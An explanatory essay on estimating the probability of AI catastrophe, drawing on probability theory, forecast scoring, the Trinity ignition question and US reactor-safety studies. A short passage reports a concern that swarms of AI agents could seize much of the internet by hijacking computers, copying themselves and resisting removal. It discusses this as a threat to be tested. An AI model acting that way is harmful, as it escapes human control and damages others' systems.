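# Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the pressure on experts to give a number

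## What a probability of catastrophe means and how it could be checked

An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is a number, usually a percentage, for how likely a person or group thinks it is that artificial intelligence will do harm on a vast scale, up to the death of everyone alive. AI researchers give these estimates in surveys, forecasters in tournaments, and company heads in interviews. Such a number is informally called p(doom), and people often quote one without giving a date or defining doom. Nuclear technology raised similar questions earlier. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had to judge whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and in the following decades the US government wanted odds for a reactor accident larger than any yet seen.

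In each of these cases, the experts had no past disasters of the right kind to count. This changes what a percentage can mean and makes it very hard to check.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The most familiar probabilities come from counting. If 3 out of every 1,000 houses in a city burn down in a year, the yearly frequency of fire is 0.3%, and anyone with the records can confirm it. A frequency always belongs to a group, which statisticians call a reference class. Wooden houses may burn more often than houses in general, so two different frequencies could apply to the same wooden house, and the records don't show which one its owner should use.

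Other probabilities are not based on counts. *Interpretations of "probability"*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of a coin that someone has tossed and then covered. The coin already shows heads or tails, so saying "50%" describes the speaker's ignorance, and it amounts to a willingness to bet on heads at even odds. This is subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. On this reading, a researcher who puts an AI catastrophe at 10% would regard odds of nine to one against as fair, although nobody who bet on human extinction could collect if they won.

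The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main concepts of probability: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, how confident a particular person is, and a physical chance that does not depend on what anyone thinks, such as the chance that a radium atom decays within a year. A p(doom) is a statement of personal confidence, but it is easy to mistake for a physical chance. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, both may be reporting their own confidence accurately. They contradict each other only if each also claims that the evidence they share supports that number.

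The best-known statement of the gap comes from an economist. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the case is close to unique. A champagne producer faces risk when bottles burst, because he can't predict which ones will go but loses such a steady share that he can treat the loss as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the factory faces uncertainty, because there are too few similar decisions to tabulate. Knight calls it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that the manufacturer's judgement is correct.

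An AI catastrophe belongs in the same category as the factory example, and is an even clearer case. Knight did not rule out putting a number on such cases. He observed that people facing unique decisions form something like a probability and act on it, and that when only a single case is at stake, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. He also treated the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty as a matter of degree, since nothing is so unlike everything else that no comparison is possible. But he insisted that a person in this position makes two judgements, an estimate and a judgement of how reliable that estimate is. A bare percentage conveys only the estimate.

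Two common complaints about catastrophe figures concern that missing second judgement. False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows, as when someone with only a hunch says 13.7%. Model uncertainty is the chance that the argument or model behind an estimate is wrong, and it can be far larger than the estimate. If one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, a calculated probability of one in a billion deserves little trust. According to a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), this sort of ignorance outweighs randomness in AI risk, so the brief recommends reporting more than a single probability.

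### The event, the deadline and the conditions

A probability needs a statement that will turn out true or false. "AI catastrophe: 10%" doesn't supply one.

A probability of catastrophe depends first on which event counts as one. Studies define catastrophe differently; one possible definition is the death of more than 10% of people within five years, which at today's population means over 800 million deaths. Extinction is far narrower. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that it would require the loss of virtually all humans across every environment they inhabit, with any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Permanent loss of control over AI systems is a different event, because it need not begin with mass death. A sudden extinction would also meet the 10% threshold, so a consistent forecaster must give a catastrophe defined that way at least as high a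 probability as sudden extinction. Two people who both say "10%" may be estimating different events, in which case their matching numbers are a coincidence.

The deadline can matter just as much. To compare figures with different time spans, one can assume the danger is the same every year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the standard formula for this, in which an event with a constant rate μ has a probability of 1 − e^(−μt) of happening within t years.

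A 10% probability of catastrophe over ten years means a 90% chance of getting through the decade without one. If every year carries the same risk p, then (1 − p)^10 = 0.9, which gives 1 − p ≈ 0.9895 and p ≈ 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly low because each later year's risk applies only if the earlier years passed safely. This shortcut is much less accurate for larger risks or longer spans. A risk of 10% per decade, sustained for a century, gives a total probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, whereas multiplying by ten would give 100%.

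If an estimate gives no date, readers can't tell what yearly risk it implies. Ten percent by 2100, counted from 2026, is about 0.14% a year, roughly a seventh of the yearly risk in "10% within ten years".

The yearly risk from AI is probably not even roughly constant, because both the systems and the precautions change from year to year. Many of the arguments for worry also place the danger around a particular event, such as the arrival of AI that outperforms people at most work. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the formula still works with a varying rate if μ is taken as the average over the period. The 1.05% is then useful for comparison, but it may not be the risk in any actual year.

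The conditions attached to a probability are the easiest part to leave out. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual definition of the probability of A given B as the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance that AI overtakes human ability by 2040 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. If catastrophe could come no other way, her overall figure is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. She could therefore tell one journalist "20%" and another "10%" without having changed her mind.

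Estimates can also be conditional on assumptions about human behaviour. The probability of catastrophe if companies carry on as they are can be very different from the probability all things considered, which includes the chance that governments or companies become alarmed and act. If people heed a warning, they may make catastrophe less likely, so a decade without one would be little evidence of whether the warning was sound.

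### Scoring the forecaster

If nobody can form a group of similar catastrophes, it may still be possible to group one person's judgments. Knight noticed that one can take "decisions of the same man in all sorts of situations" and ask how often that person is right. Modern forecasting research uses much the same method. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events to which she gave 10% happens, and likewise for her other probabilities.

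The standard measure comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast, a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores were twice as large and ranged from 0 to 2.

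He illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another and said 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42, despite being perfectly calibrated. Because calibrated forecasts can still be close to useless, the score also rewards forecasters for moving towards 0% or 100% when they have grounds to.

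Hedging worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. If she believes the probability is q but announces p, she should expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. For rare events, though, the penalty is small in absolute terms. Someone who believes 10% and says 1% adds 0.0081 to an expected score of 0.09.

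Now apply the score to a single forecast of catastrophe.

| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose the deadline passes without a catastrophe. Forecasts of 1% and 10% then get Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.01, a difference smaller than the penalty for one mediocre forecast of tomorrow's rain. The first forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.90. The ratio is 1.1, so anyone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the lower number by odds of only 11 to 10. Telling them apart would take a long series of separate, comparable questions, and nobody has such a series for the end of civilisation.

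Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to score one that came true. Any record people can examine will be one in which extinction did not happen. The lowest forecast will always score best on such a record, and 0% will score perfectly, so a good score is not evidence of good judgement.

The remaining option is to test people on questions that do get answers and hope that the skill carries over. Several studies have asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions, about AI. The carry-over is an assumption, though a reasonable one to start from. The Weather Bureau staff who tried out Brier's score were forecasting rain for six-hour periods, so they learned within the day whether they had been right. Knight thought that people judge each other's foresight within a more or less defined field, and forecasting elections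 or commodity prices may be a different field from forecasting the long-run behaviour of machines that don't yet exist.

### What an empty record can show

The fact that the disaster has not happened so far is also evidence. Medicine has a tool for using this kind of evidence, because surgeons often need to tell patients about complications they have never seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents the rule of three, which sets the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk at 3/n when no event has occurred in n patients and n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can say that the risk of death is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero.

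The 3 comes from finding the highest risk that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no events. If each of n independent trials carries a risk p, that chance is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

By the same rule, operators would need about three million years of operation without an accident to show from the record alone that a machine's yearly accident probability is below one in a million. Even with a hundred identical machines running at once, they would need 30,000 years. Claims of that kind therefore have to rely on a model or on judgement.

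The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, which people sometimes mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, warns that the rule can make a side effect that never appeared in the trials look more frequent than it is. With few observations, the limit is very high. Under the exact version of the formula, ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above about 26%, and even that treats ten different generations of technology as repetitions of the same trial.

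Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue against relying on such bounds at all. They favour the Bayesian approach, in which one starts from a prior (what one believed before seeing the data) and revises it. They argue that trying to start from no opinion doesn't solve the problem, because different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting advice. After ten years without a catastrophe, for example, a prior that treats every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives about 8% for the eleventh year. Another textbook prior, which puts more weight near the two ends, gives about 4.5%. Neither figure reflects any knowledge about AI. Winkler and his co-authors would rather have analysts use everything they know and be candid about it, since a deliberately cautious number can backfire when used in a decision. This is good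 advice for a surgeon, who can draw on similar operations, but an estimate for an unprecedented event depends almost entirely on the prior, and the experts' disagreement is mostly about that prior.

Humanity's survival is the longest clean record available for estimating extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors examined which natural extinction rates are consistent with the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. At a risk of one in 14,000 a year, the species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so they treat that rate as an almost certain upper limit. They think the true rate is likely below one in 87,000 a year. These estimates could be biased because only a species that has survived can make them. In the simplest model of that bias, the limits changed by less than a factor of two. The bias became severe only if scientific observers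 take a fixed and very long time to emerge, which Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors found implausible.

That reassurance covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and other dangers that the ancestors of modern humans survived. The paper states that it offers no similar guarantee for dangers they did not face, such as nuclear and biological warfare. Advanced AI, which they also did not face, has a record of only a few years.

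The outcome will rarely show whether a particular figure was right, so readers have to judge it by where it came from and how it was used. They can examine who asked for the number and why, whether it came from a calculation, a survey or a guess, and what uncertainty its makers left out. They can also look at how other people used it, which was not always as its makers intended.

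## The 1945 atomic test and the odds of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out the theory of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked the others what such a bomb would do to the air around it. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, told the story in a 1991 interview. Horgan (2015) published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

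An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Light nuclei can release energy by fusing, if they are hot enough. Teller worried that the explosion might fuse nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, and that the energy released might heat nearby nuclei enough to fuse too, spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. There was a similar question about the hydrogen in the oceans.

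Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run Los Alamos, thought the risk of igniting the atmosphere serious enough to take to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller was quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer once he got back. Teller later had Emil Konopinski do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos. At this stage the physicists wanted to know whether the reaction could happen at all, and nobody was asking for a percentage.

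### Energy gained and energy lost

A fire spreads only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller applied this criterion to the air in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602.

The energy gained depends on how often nitrogen nuclei collide, how many collisions cause a reaction, and how much energy each reaction releases. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the energy gained. In their more extreme version, every collision in which the nuclei touched caused a reaction, and each reaction released the most energy possible. Experimenters had fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen, and even at their peak those reactions were only about a sixteenth as likely as the reactions the physicists assumed.

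Most of the energy is lost as radiation. Fast electrons give off light and X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and because air is transparent to this radiation, the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the losses by the gains at each temperature and called the result the safety factor. A safety factor above 1 means the reaction dies out.

The safety factor stayed above 1 throughout. According to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, no self-propagating chain was likely to start "whatever the temperature" of the heated air. The three were bothered that the factor shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees). But heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would take the complete fission of over a thousand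 tonnes of bomb material. In a ball that size, radiation would also carry off a significant amount of energy by colliding with hot electrons, which is called the inverse Compton effect, after Arthur Compton.

A safety factor of 1.6 means that, on the assumptions made, energy losses exceed gains by 60%. It doesn't give the probability of ignition, just as knowing that a bridge can bear twice its heaviest load doesn't give the odds of collapse. To get a probability, Konopinski and his colleagues would have had to estimate how likely it was that the real reaction rates or losses differed from their assumed values by enough for gains to match losses. They didn't attempt this, and they used exaggerated inputs rather than best guesses.

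### What the physicists wrote down, and when

The Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946 and stayed secret until February 1973. These dates may help explain why Jason Matheny, when he directed CSET, claimed that physicists did not do the calculations showing ignition to be impossible until after the test. Bethe's account contradicts this claim. He did his own calculation in 1942 and recalled that the matter was "absolutely clear" before Trinity. Konopinski and Teller also seem to have written an earlier, unpublished report in 1943. Still, the detailed argument that outsiders can now check dates from thirteen months after the explosion, and the evidence for what the physicists believed on the day is mostly memory.

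Later accounts of the risk vary in confidence. In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so the contrast suited him. LA-602 concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allows a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. A year later David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere.

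The further work came late. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and a government official asked the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to respond. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) described the laboratory's computer simulations. Its staff simulated a 375-megaton bomb and assumed nitrogen reactions far more likely than any measured. The reactions in the air added less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy before they stopped. The staff also modelled a sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, and the reactions did not sustain themselves there either. By then experimenters had measured the nitrogen reaction for which LA-602 had relied on a guess. Batzel, the laboratory's director, called ignition "completely impossible".

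The weapons laboratory had an obvious interest in that answer, but its calculation used new measurements and methods and reached the same result by a wider margin. There is no serious case today that the Trinity test could have ignited the atmosphere. It is harder to settle what someone could reasonably have believed in 1945, before those measurements existed.

### Compton's odds

The ignition story usually comes with a number, which first appeared in print fourteen years after the test. On 8 March 1959 the *American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, published an article by the novelist Pearl Buck based on an interview with Compton. The physicist Adrian Kent cites the article directly in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He writes that Compton reportedly said he would not have gone ahead if the chances of global catastrophe had proved greater than three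 in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, also gives the threshold as three in a million.

Other retellings change the number from three in a million to one in three million, which is one-ninth as large. Horgan reports odds "slightly less" than one in three million. So does The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), an article about the physicist Max Tegmark, who has named the probability of losing control of AI the "Compton constant". These later retellings also present the number as the calculated risk. In the version Kent gives, three in a million is the highest risk Compton would accept, and the calculated risk is lower by an unstated amount.

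Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one. He still thinks Compton probably gave the figure, since Compton never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. This inference is fair but weak, because Compton died only three years after the article appeared. Ball is more doubtful about the interview itself. Many of the quotations in Buck's article match, almost word for word, passages in Compton's 1956 book about the bomb project.

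Bethe rejected the figure whenever it came up, but his explanations of it varied. In his reply to Dudley in the *Bulletin*, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. Ball quotes him as saying that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The two explanations don't fit together very well, since one blames Buck and the other blames Compton, but in both the figure did not come from a calculation. Bethe also said in 1991 that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's much better ones.

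If Compton did hold the view that Buck reported, it deserves attention as a decision about acceptable risk, even though it was no good as an estimate. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent uses this kind of calculation to argue that physicists tend to take small risks of global catastrophe too lightly, and that people with no stake in an experiment should debate the acceptable risk well beforehand. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind, which, taken literally, rules out any threshold above zero.

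The other number people cite has even less support. Matheny wrote that "by one account" Fermi had put the probability of ignition as high as 10%, but didn't say whose account it was. Bethe, however, said that Fermi didn't believe ignition was possible and offered bets on it just before the test to relieve the tension. The 10% figure is hearsay and can't be relied on as an expert's estimate.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

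Bethe called ignition impossible, while LA-602 ends by recommending more work. Both positions make sense, because whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere was already a fixed fact, just as a covered coin is already heads or tails, but the physicists could still have got the answer wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this model uncertainty into a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is then

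P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A), the figure the experts report, is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed.

Suppose experts calculate that the probability of a disaster is one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The total risk is the sum of 0.999 × 0.000001, or almost one in a million, if the argument is sound, and 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, if it is flawed. That comes to about 11 in a million, most of it from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

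The total also depends heavily on the risk given a flaw, which Ord and colleagues concede is generally the hardest term to estimate. If that risk is 1 in 10, the total rises to about 101 in a million. If it is 1 in 10,000, the total is 1.1 in a million, and the original estimate was about right.

There is more evidence about the chance of a flaw. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though the sums are simple and a patient's life may depend on them. Neither rate applies directly to a physics report that several of the best theorists alive had worked on, but they make a flaw rate of one in a billion very hard to believe.

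If a calculation finds that a catastrophe is impossible, P(X|A) is zero, but the second half of the formula remains. For the atmosphere, that half is the chance that Konopinski and his colleagues had made a serious mistake, multiplied by the chance that the air would burn if they had. The latter was surely small too, because a mistake in the argument would not by itself mean that nitrogen could burn.

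A later safety argument was flawed, but its conclusion held up. In 2000 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York started up a particle collider after physicists had argued that it could not destroy the Earth, partly because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored the same survivorship bias that affects estimates from humanity's long record. After correcting for the bias, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

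One objection to the formula is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but a reported figure of one in a billion can fall almost no further, so nearly any alternative raises the total. Another objection is that no argument is ever certain, so the formula would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so not dropping it seems equally likely to do so and the two risks cancel. For real hazards, they recommend adding independent arguments, since all of them would have to fail together. Batzel added one to the ignition case in 1975 by noting that stars contain hot nitrogen and have had billions of years to react, yet astronomers have never seen the effects that unusually reactive nitrogen would cause.

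### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Ord and colleagues, its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. *experiment in annihilation* repeats similar newspaper figures from the next month, with 4 to 6 megatons expected and about 14 released. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

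The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the breakdown of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. They assumed this reaction would contribute nothing, but it produced most of the energy.

This happened at the laboratory that had produced LA-602, less than eight years later, in the same branch of physics and with lives at stake. The ignition report was not necessarily as unreliable, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to overstate the danger, while the bomb designers were trying to predict a yield and could err in either direction. But overstating the known reactions doesn't protect against overlooking another one. The ignition team looked for others, including reactions with protons in steam thrown up from the sea, but conceded that they might have missed some other kind of burning. The designers of Bravo made roughly that sort of omission.

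One bad prediction shows that experts can leave out something important even when they are working on a dangerous bomb, but it isn't enough to estimate how often such predictions are wrong.

### What would count as the calculation for AI

In September 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* drew a lesson for AI from the ignition story. The commentary responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. One of Amodei's concerns was that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet by turning other people's computers into a network under its control. The commentary agrees that this possibility deserves serious investigation. But it objects that almost any sacrifice looks acceptable when weighed against extinction, even though the severity of an outcome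 is little evidence of its likelihood. It recommends the example of Bethe and Konopinski, who worked through the physics of an alarming hypothesis before the test went ahead.

The point about severity is right, and people who quote catastrophe figures do sometimes forget it. But the history supports the commentary less than it seems to. In 1942 Teller had a question and a possible mechanism, not extraordinary evidence, and his colleagues took it on themselves to show that the bomb was safe. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if they had failed. If AI companies followed that example, whoever wanted to go ahead would have to show that it was safe, and a person raising an alarm would need only a plausible mechanism to get the safety work started.

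It is unclear what calculation AI researchers would do to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. When Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, Bethe could settle the question because he had a theory of the mechanism. He knew how nuclei repel each other, how much energy a reaction can release and how matter radiates energy when it is hot. Where they lacked a number, he and his colleagues could assume the worst value physics allowed and check whether the air would still cool. Nitrogen also behaves the same way every time, so researchers at Livermore could check the answer thirty years later.

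AI has no accepted theory of this kind. Nobody can calculate from a system's size and training what it will try to do or whether people could stop it. Researchers have no agreed worst-case value to put into such a calculation, and the next system may behave differently from the last. They do have tests of what current systems can do, trends in the results, and arguments about how goals might go wrong, which can settle parts of the question. For example, the claim about taking over the internet depends partly on whether AI agents can break into computers, copy themselves and survive attempts to remove them, and testers can examine each of these abilities. Such results are more like the records of part failures that engineers used to estimate the risk of reactor accidents than like Bethe's calculation.

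Bethe could dismiss Teller's fear because he had a theory of how nuclei repel each other. Without it, Teller's question would have stayed open, and the lack of a calculation would not have reassured anyone watching the test. The lack of a theory is therefore no reason to dismiss a fear, though a sceptic may treat it as one. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, a sound argument for safety shrinks the area of unknown risk. Without such an argument, the whole area remains, and it could be large or small.

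The missing theory doesn't support a high number either. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate, just as it raises an extremely low one. Suppose someone estimates a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe based on an argument she thinks has an even chance of being sound, and would estimate 10% if it were unsound. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 50%. If her fallback estimate were 1%, it would give about 45%. She would have to defend the 90%, the even chance and the fallback figure largely by judgement, whereas Bethe could defend his inputs with measurements and known laws.

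## Reactor accidents and the official search for a probability, 1950 to 1979

The kind of calculation Bethe had done for the atmosphere wasn't possible for a nuclear power plant. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after operators stop the chain reaction, because the fragments of split uranium are still decaying. If nothing cools the fuel, it melts and can release a large amount of radioactivity. Physics explains why uncooled fuel melts, but nobody could use it to calculate the odds that enough pumps, valves and people would fail at the same time.

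US officials tried for almost thirty years to estimate the probability of a serious reactor accident. Until 1979, no core had melted at an ordinary commercial plant, so they had no such accidents to count. The people asking them for a number wanted it for very different reasons.

### Who wanted a probability

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces the earliest request for a probability to 1950, when a committee of experts advising on the government's reactors at Hanford, Washington, feared a more powerful explosion than anyone had previously imagined. The committee noted that other industries already calculated such risks, and said its concerns would be dispelled if someone could show that a reactor disaster had a probability of only one in a million. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to calculate probabilities but had too little operating experience and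 computing power.

One in a million therefore began as a standard that the committee hoped reactors would meet, and seven years later officials presented it as an estimate. Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, which would limit what companies had to pay after a nuclear accident, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how much damage an accident could do. Staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a 1957 report, WASH-740. They assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) failed. They calculated that this accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

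The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on a poll of experts to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. The AEC put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. The experts had very little experience to draw on, because in 1957 the United States had only a few very small military power plants and no commercial ones in operation.

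The AEC had published a detailed estimate of the damage but little more than an opinion about the odds, and critics of nuclear power quoted the damage. Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called the report an "albatross around our necks". In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, but the AEC did not publish the results. The worst case had risen to perhaps 45,000 deaths because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material.

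Officials had counted on the containment to hold in every case, so they could say that even the worst accident would not harm the public. In 1966, experts reviewing two large new reactors recognised that a molten core might melt through its steel vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that the nuclear industry could no longer call widespread damage impossible and had to argue that it was extremely improbable. To make that argument, the industry needed an estimate of the probability.

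Outsiders were asking for one as well. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska requested the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised him an entirely new revision, which it planned to produce with a few staff and about $200,000. A 1970 law required environmental impact statements, and the AEC left the most severe accidents out of them because it judged the probability of such accidents to be about one in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to support that claim with more than judgement. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards. The Joint Committee, which was losing its control over nuclear policy, also pressed for a study of accident probabilities. A lawyer for antinuclear groups then threatened to sue for the unpublished update, and AEC leaders concluded they would have to release it.

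All this pressure made a number more valuable but no easier to calculate. In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer from MIT, to plan the new study. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered.

### The estimates that failed

Hanauer had good reason to hesitate, because the AEC had already tried to estimate the probability of a major accident. For the 1965 update it hired Planning Research Corporation, which concluded from the limited operating data that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, Wellock points out, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. The figure was only an upper limit, and by the rule of three a short operating record gives a high limit, but it did not help an agency that wanted to reassure people.

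A second attempt combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems. It put the probability of an accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Even the highest figure implied an average of only one accident per 100 million years of a reactor's operation, and the lowest implied an expected wait of about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC's regulatory staff concluded that these estimates were useless. The two methods had given answers to the same question that differed by a factor of at least 200,000.

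The worst disagreement was about emergency shutdown. About once a year, each plant had a minor upset, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam system, after which the control rods had to stop the chain reaction. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in every 1,000 times it was needed. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have roughly one failed shutdown a year.

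General Electric replied that the odds were less than one in 400 trillion (2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵). The AEC's staff used one in 1,000, and experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Hanauer called General Electric's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can easily produce a number that small. If five safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are unrelated, all five fail together with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. But the failures may be related. Epler had allowed for an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that could disable several safeguards at once, and such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

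Ord and colleagues' formula, which accounts for the chance that an argument is flawed, shows why the company's figure was unreliable. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance that its engineers had overlooked a shared defect, and that such a defect would make shutdown fail once in 1,000 times. That possibility alone would add 10⁻⁹ to the probability of failure, about 400,000 times the company's whole estimate.

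This dispute led the AEC's staff to adopt informal targets of at most one in a million for the probability of a major accident and at most one in ten million for any particular type of accident. Wellock notes that nobody could verify such targets without generations of operating experience. The figure that the Hanford committee had wished for in 1950 was now a goal for regulators, but no one had yet shown that any reactor met it.

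### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's study took three years, about 60 people and some $4 million. Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. Before the final report came out, Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the report in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

The study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. This method, which some AI researchers have since borrowed, involves listing the chains of failures that could lead to harm and combining their probabilities. No commercial reactor of the usual water-cooled type had ever melted its fuel, so the team worked from the failure rates of parts such as pumps, valves and switches, which fail more often. The few hundred reactor-years of experience did not give reliable rates for most of these parts,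 so the team also used rates from other industries, including coal-fired power stations and chemical plants.

An event tree starts with a failure and works forwards. In the team's simplified example, a large cooling pipe breaks. What happens next depends on electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air in the building, and the containment. Each of the four can work or fail, which gives 2⁴ = 16 sequences. About half make no sense, because none of the other systems can run without electricity. The analyst removes these and multiplies the probabilities along each remaining branch.

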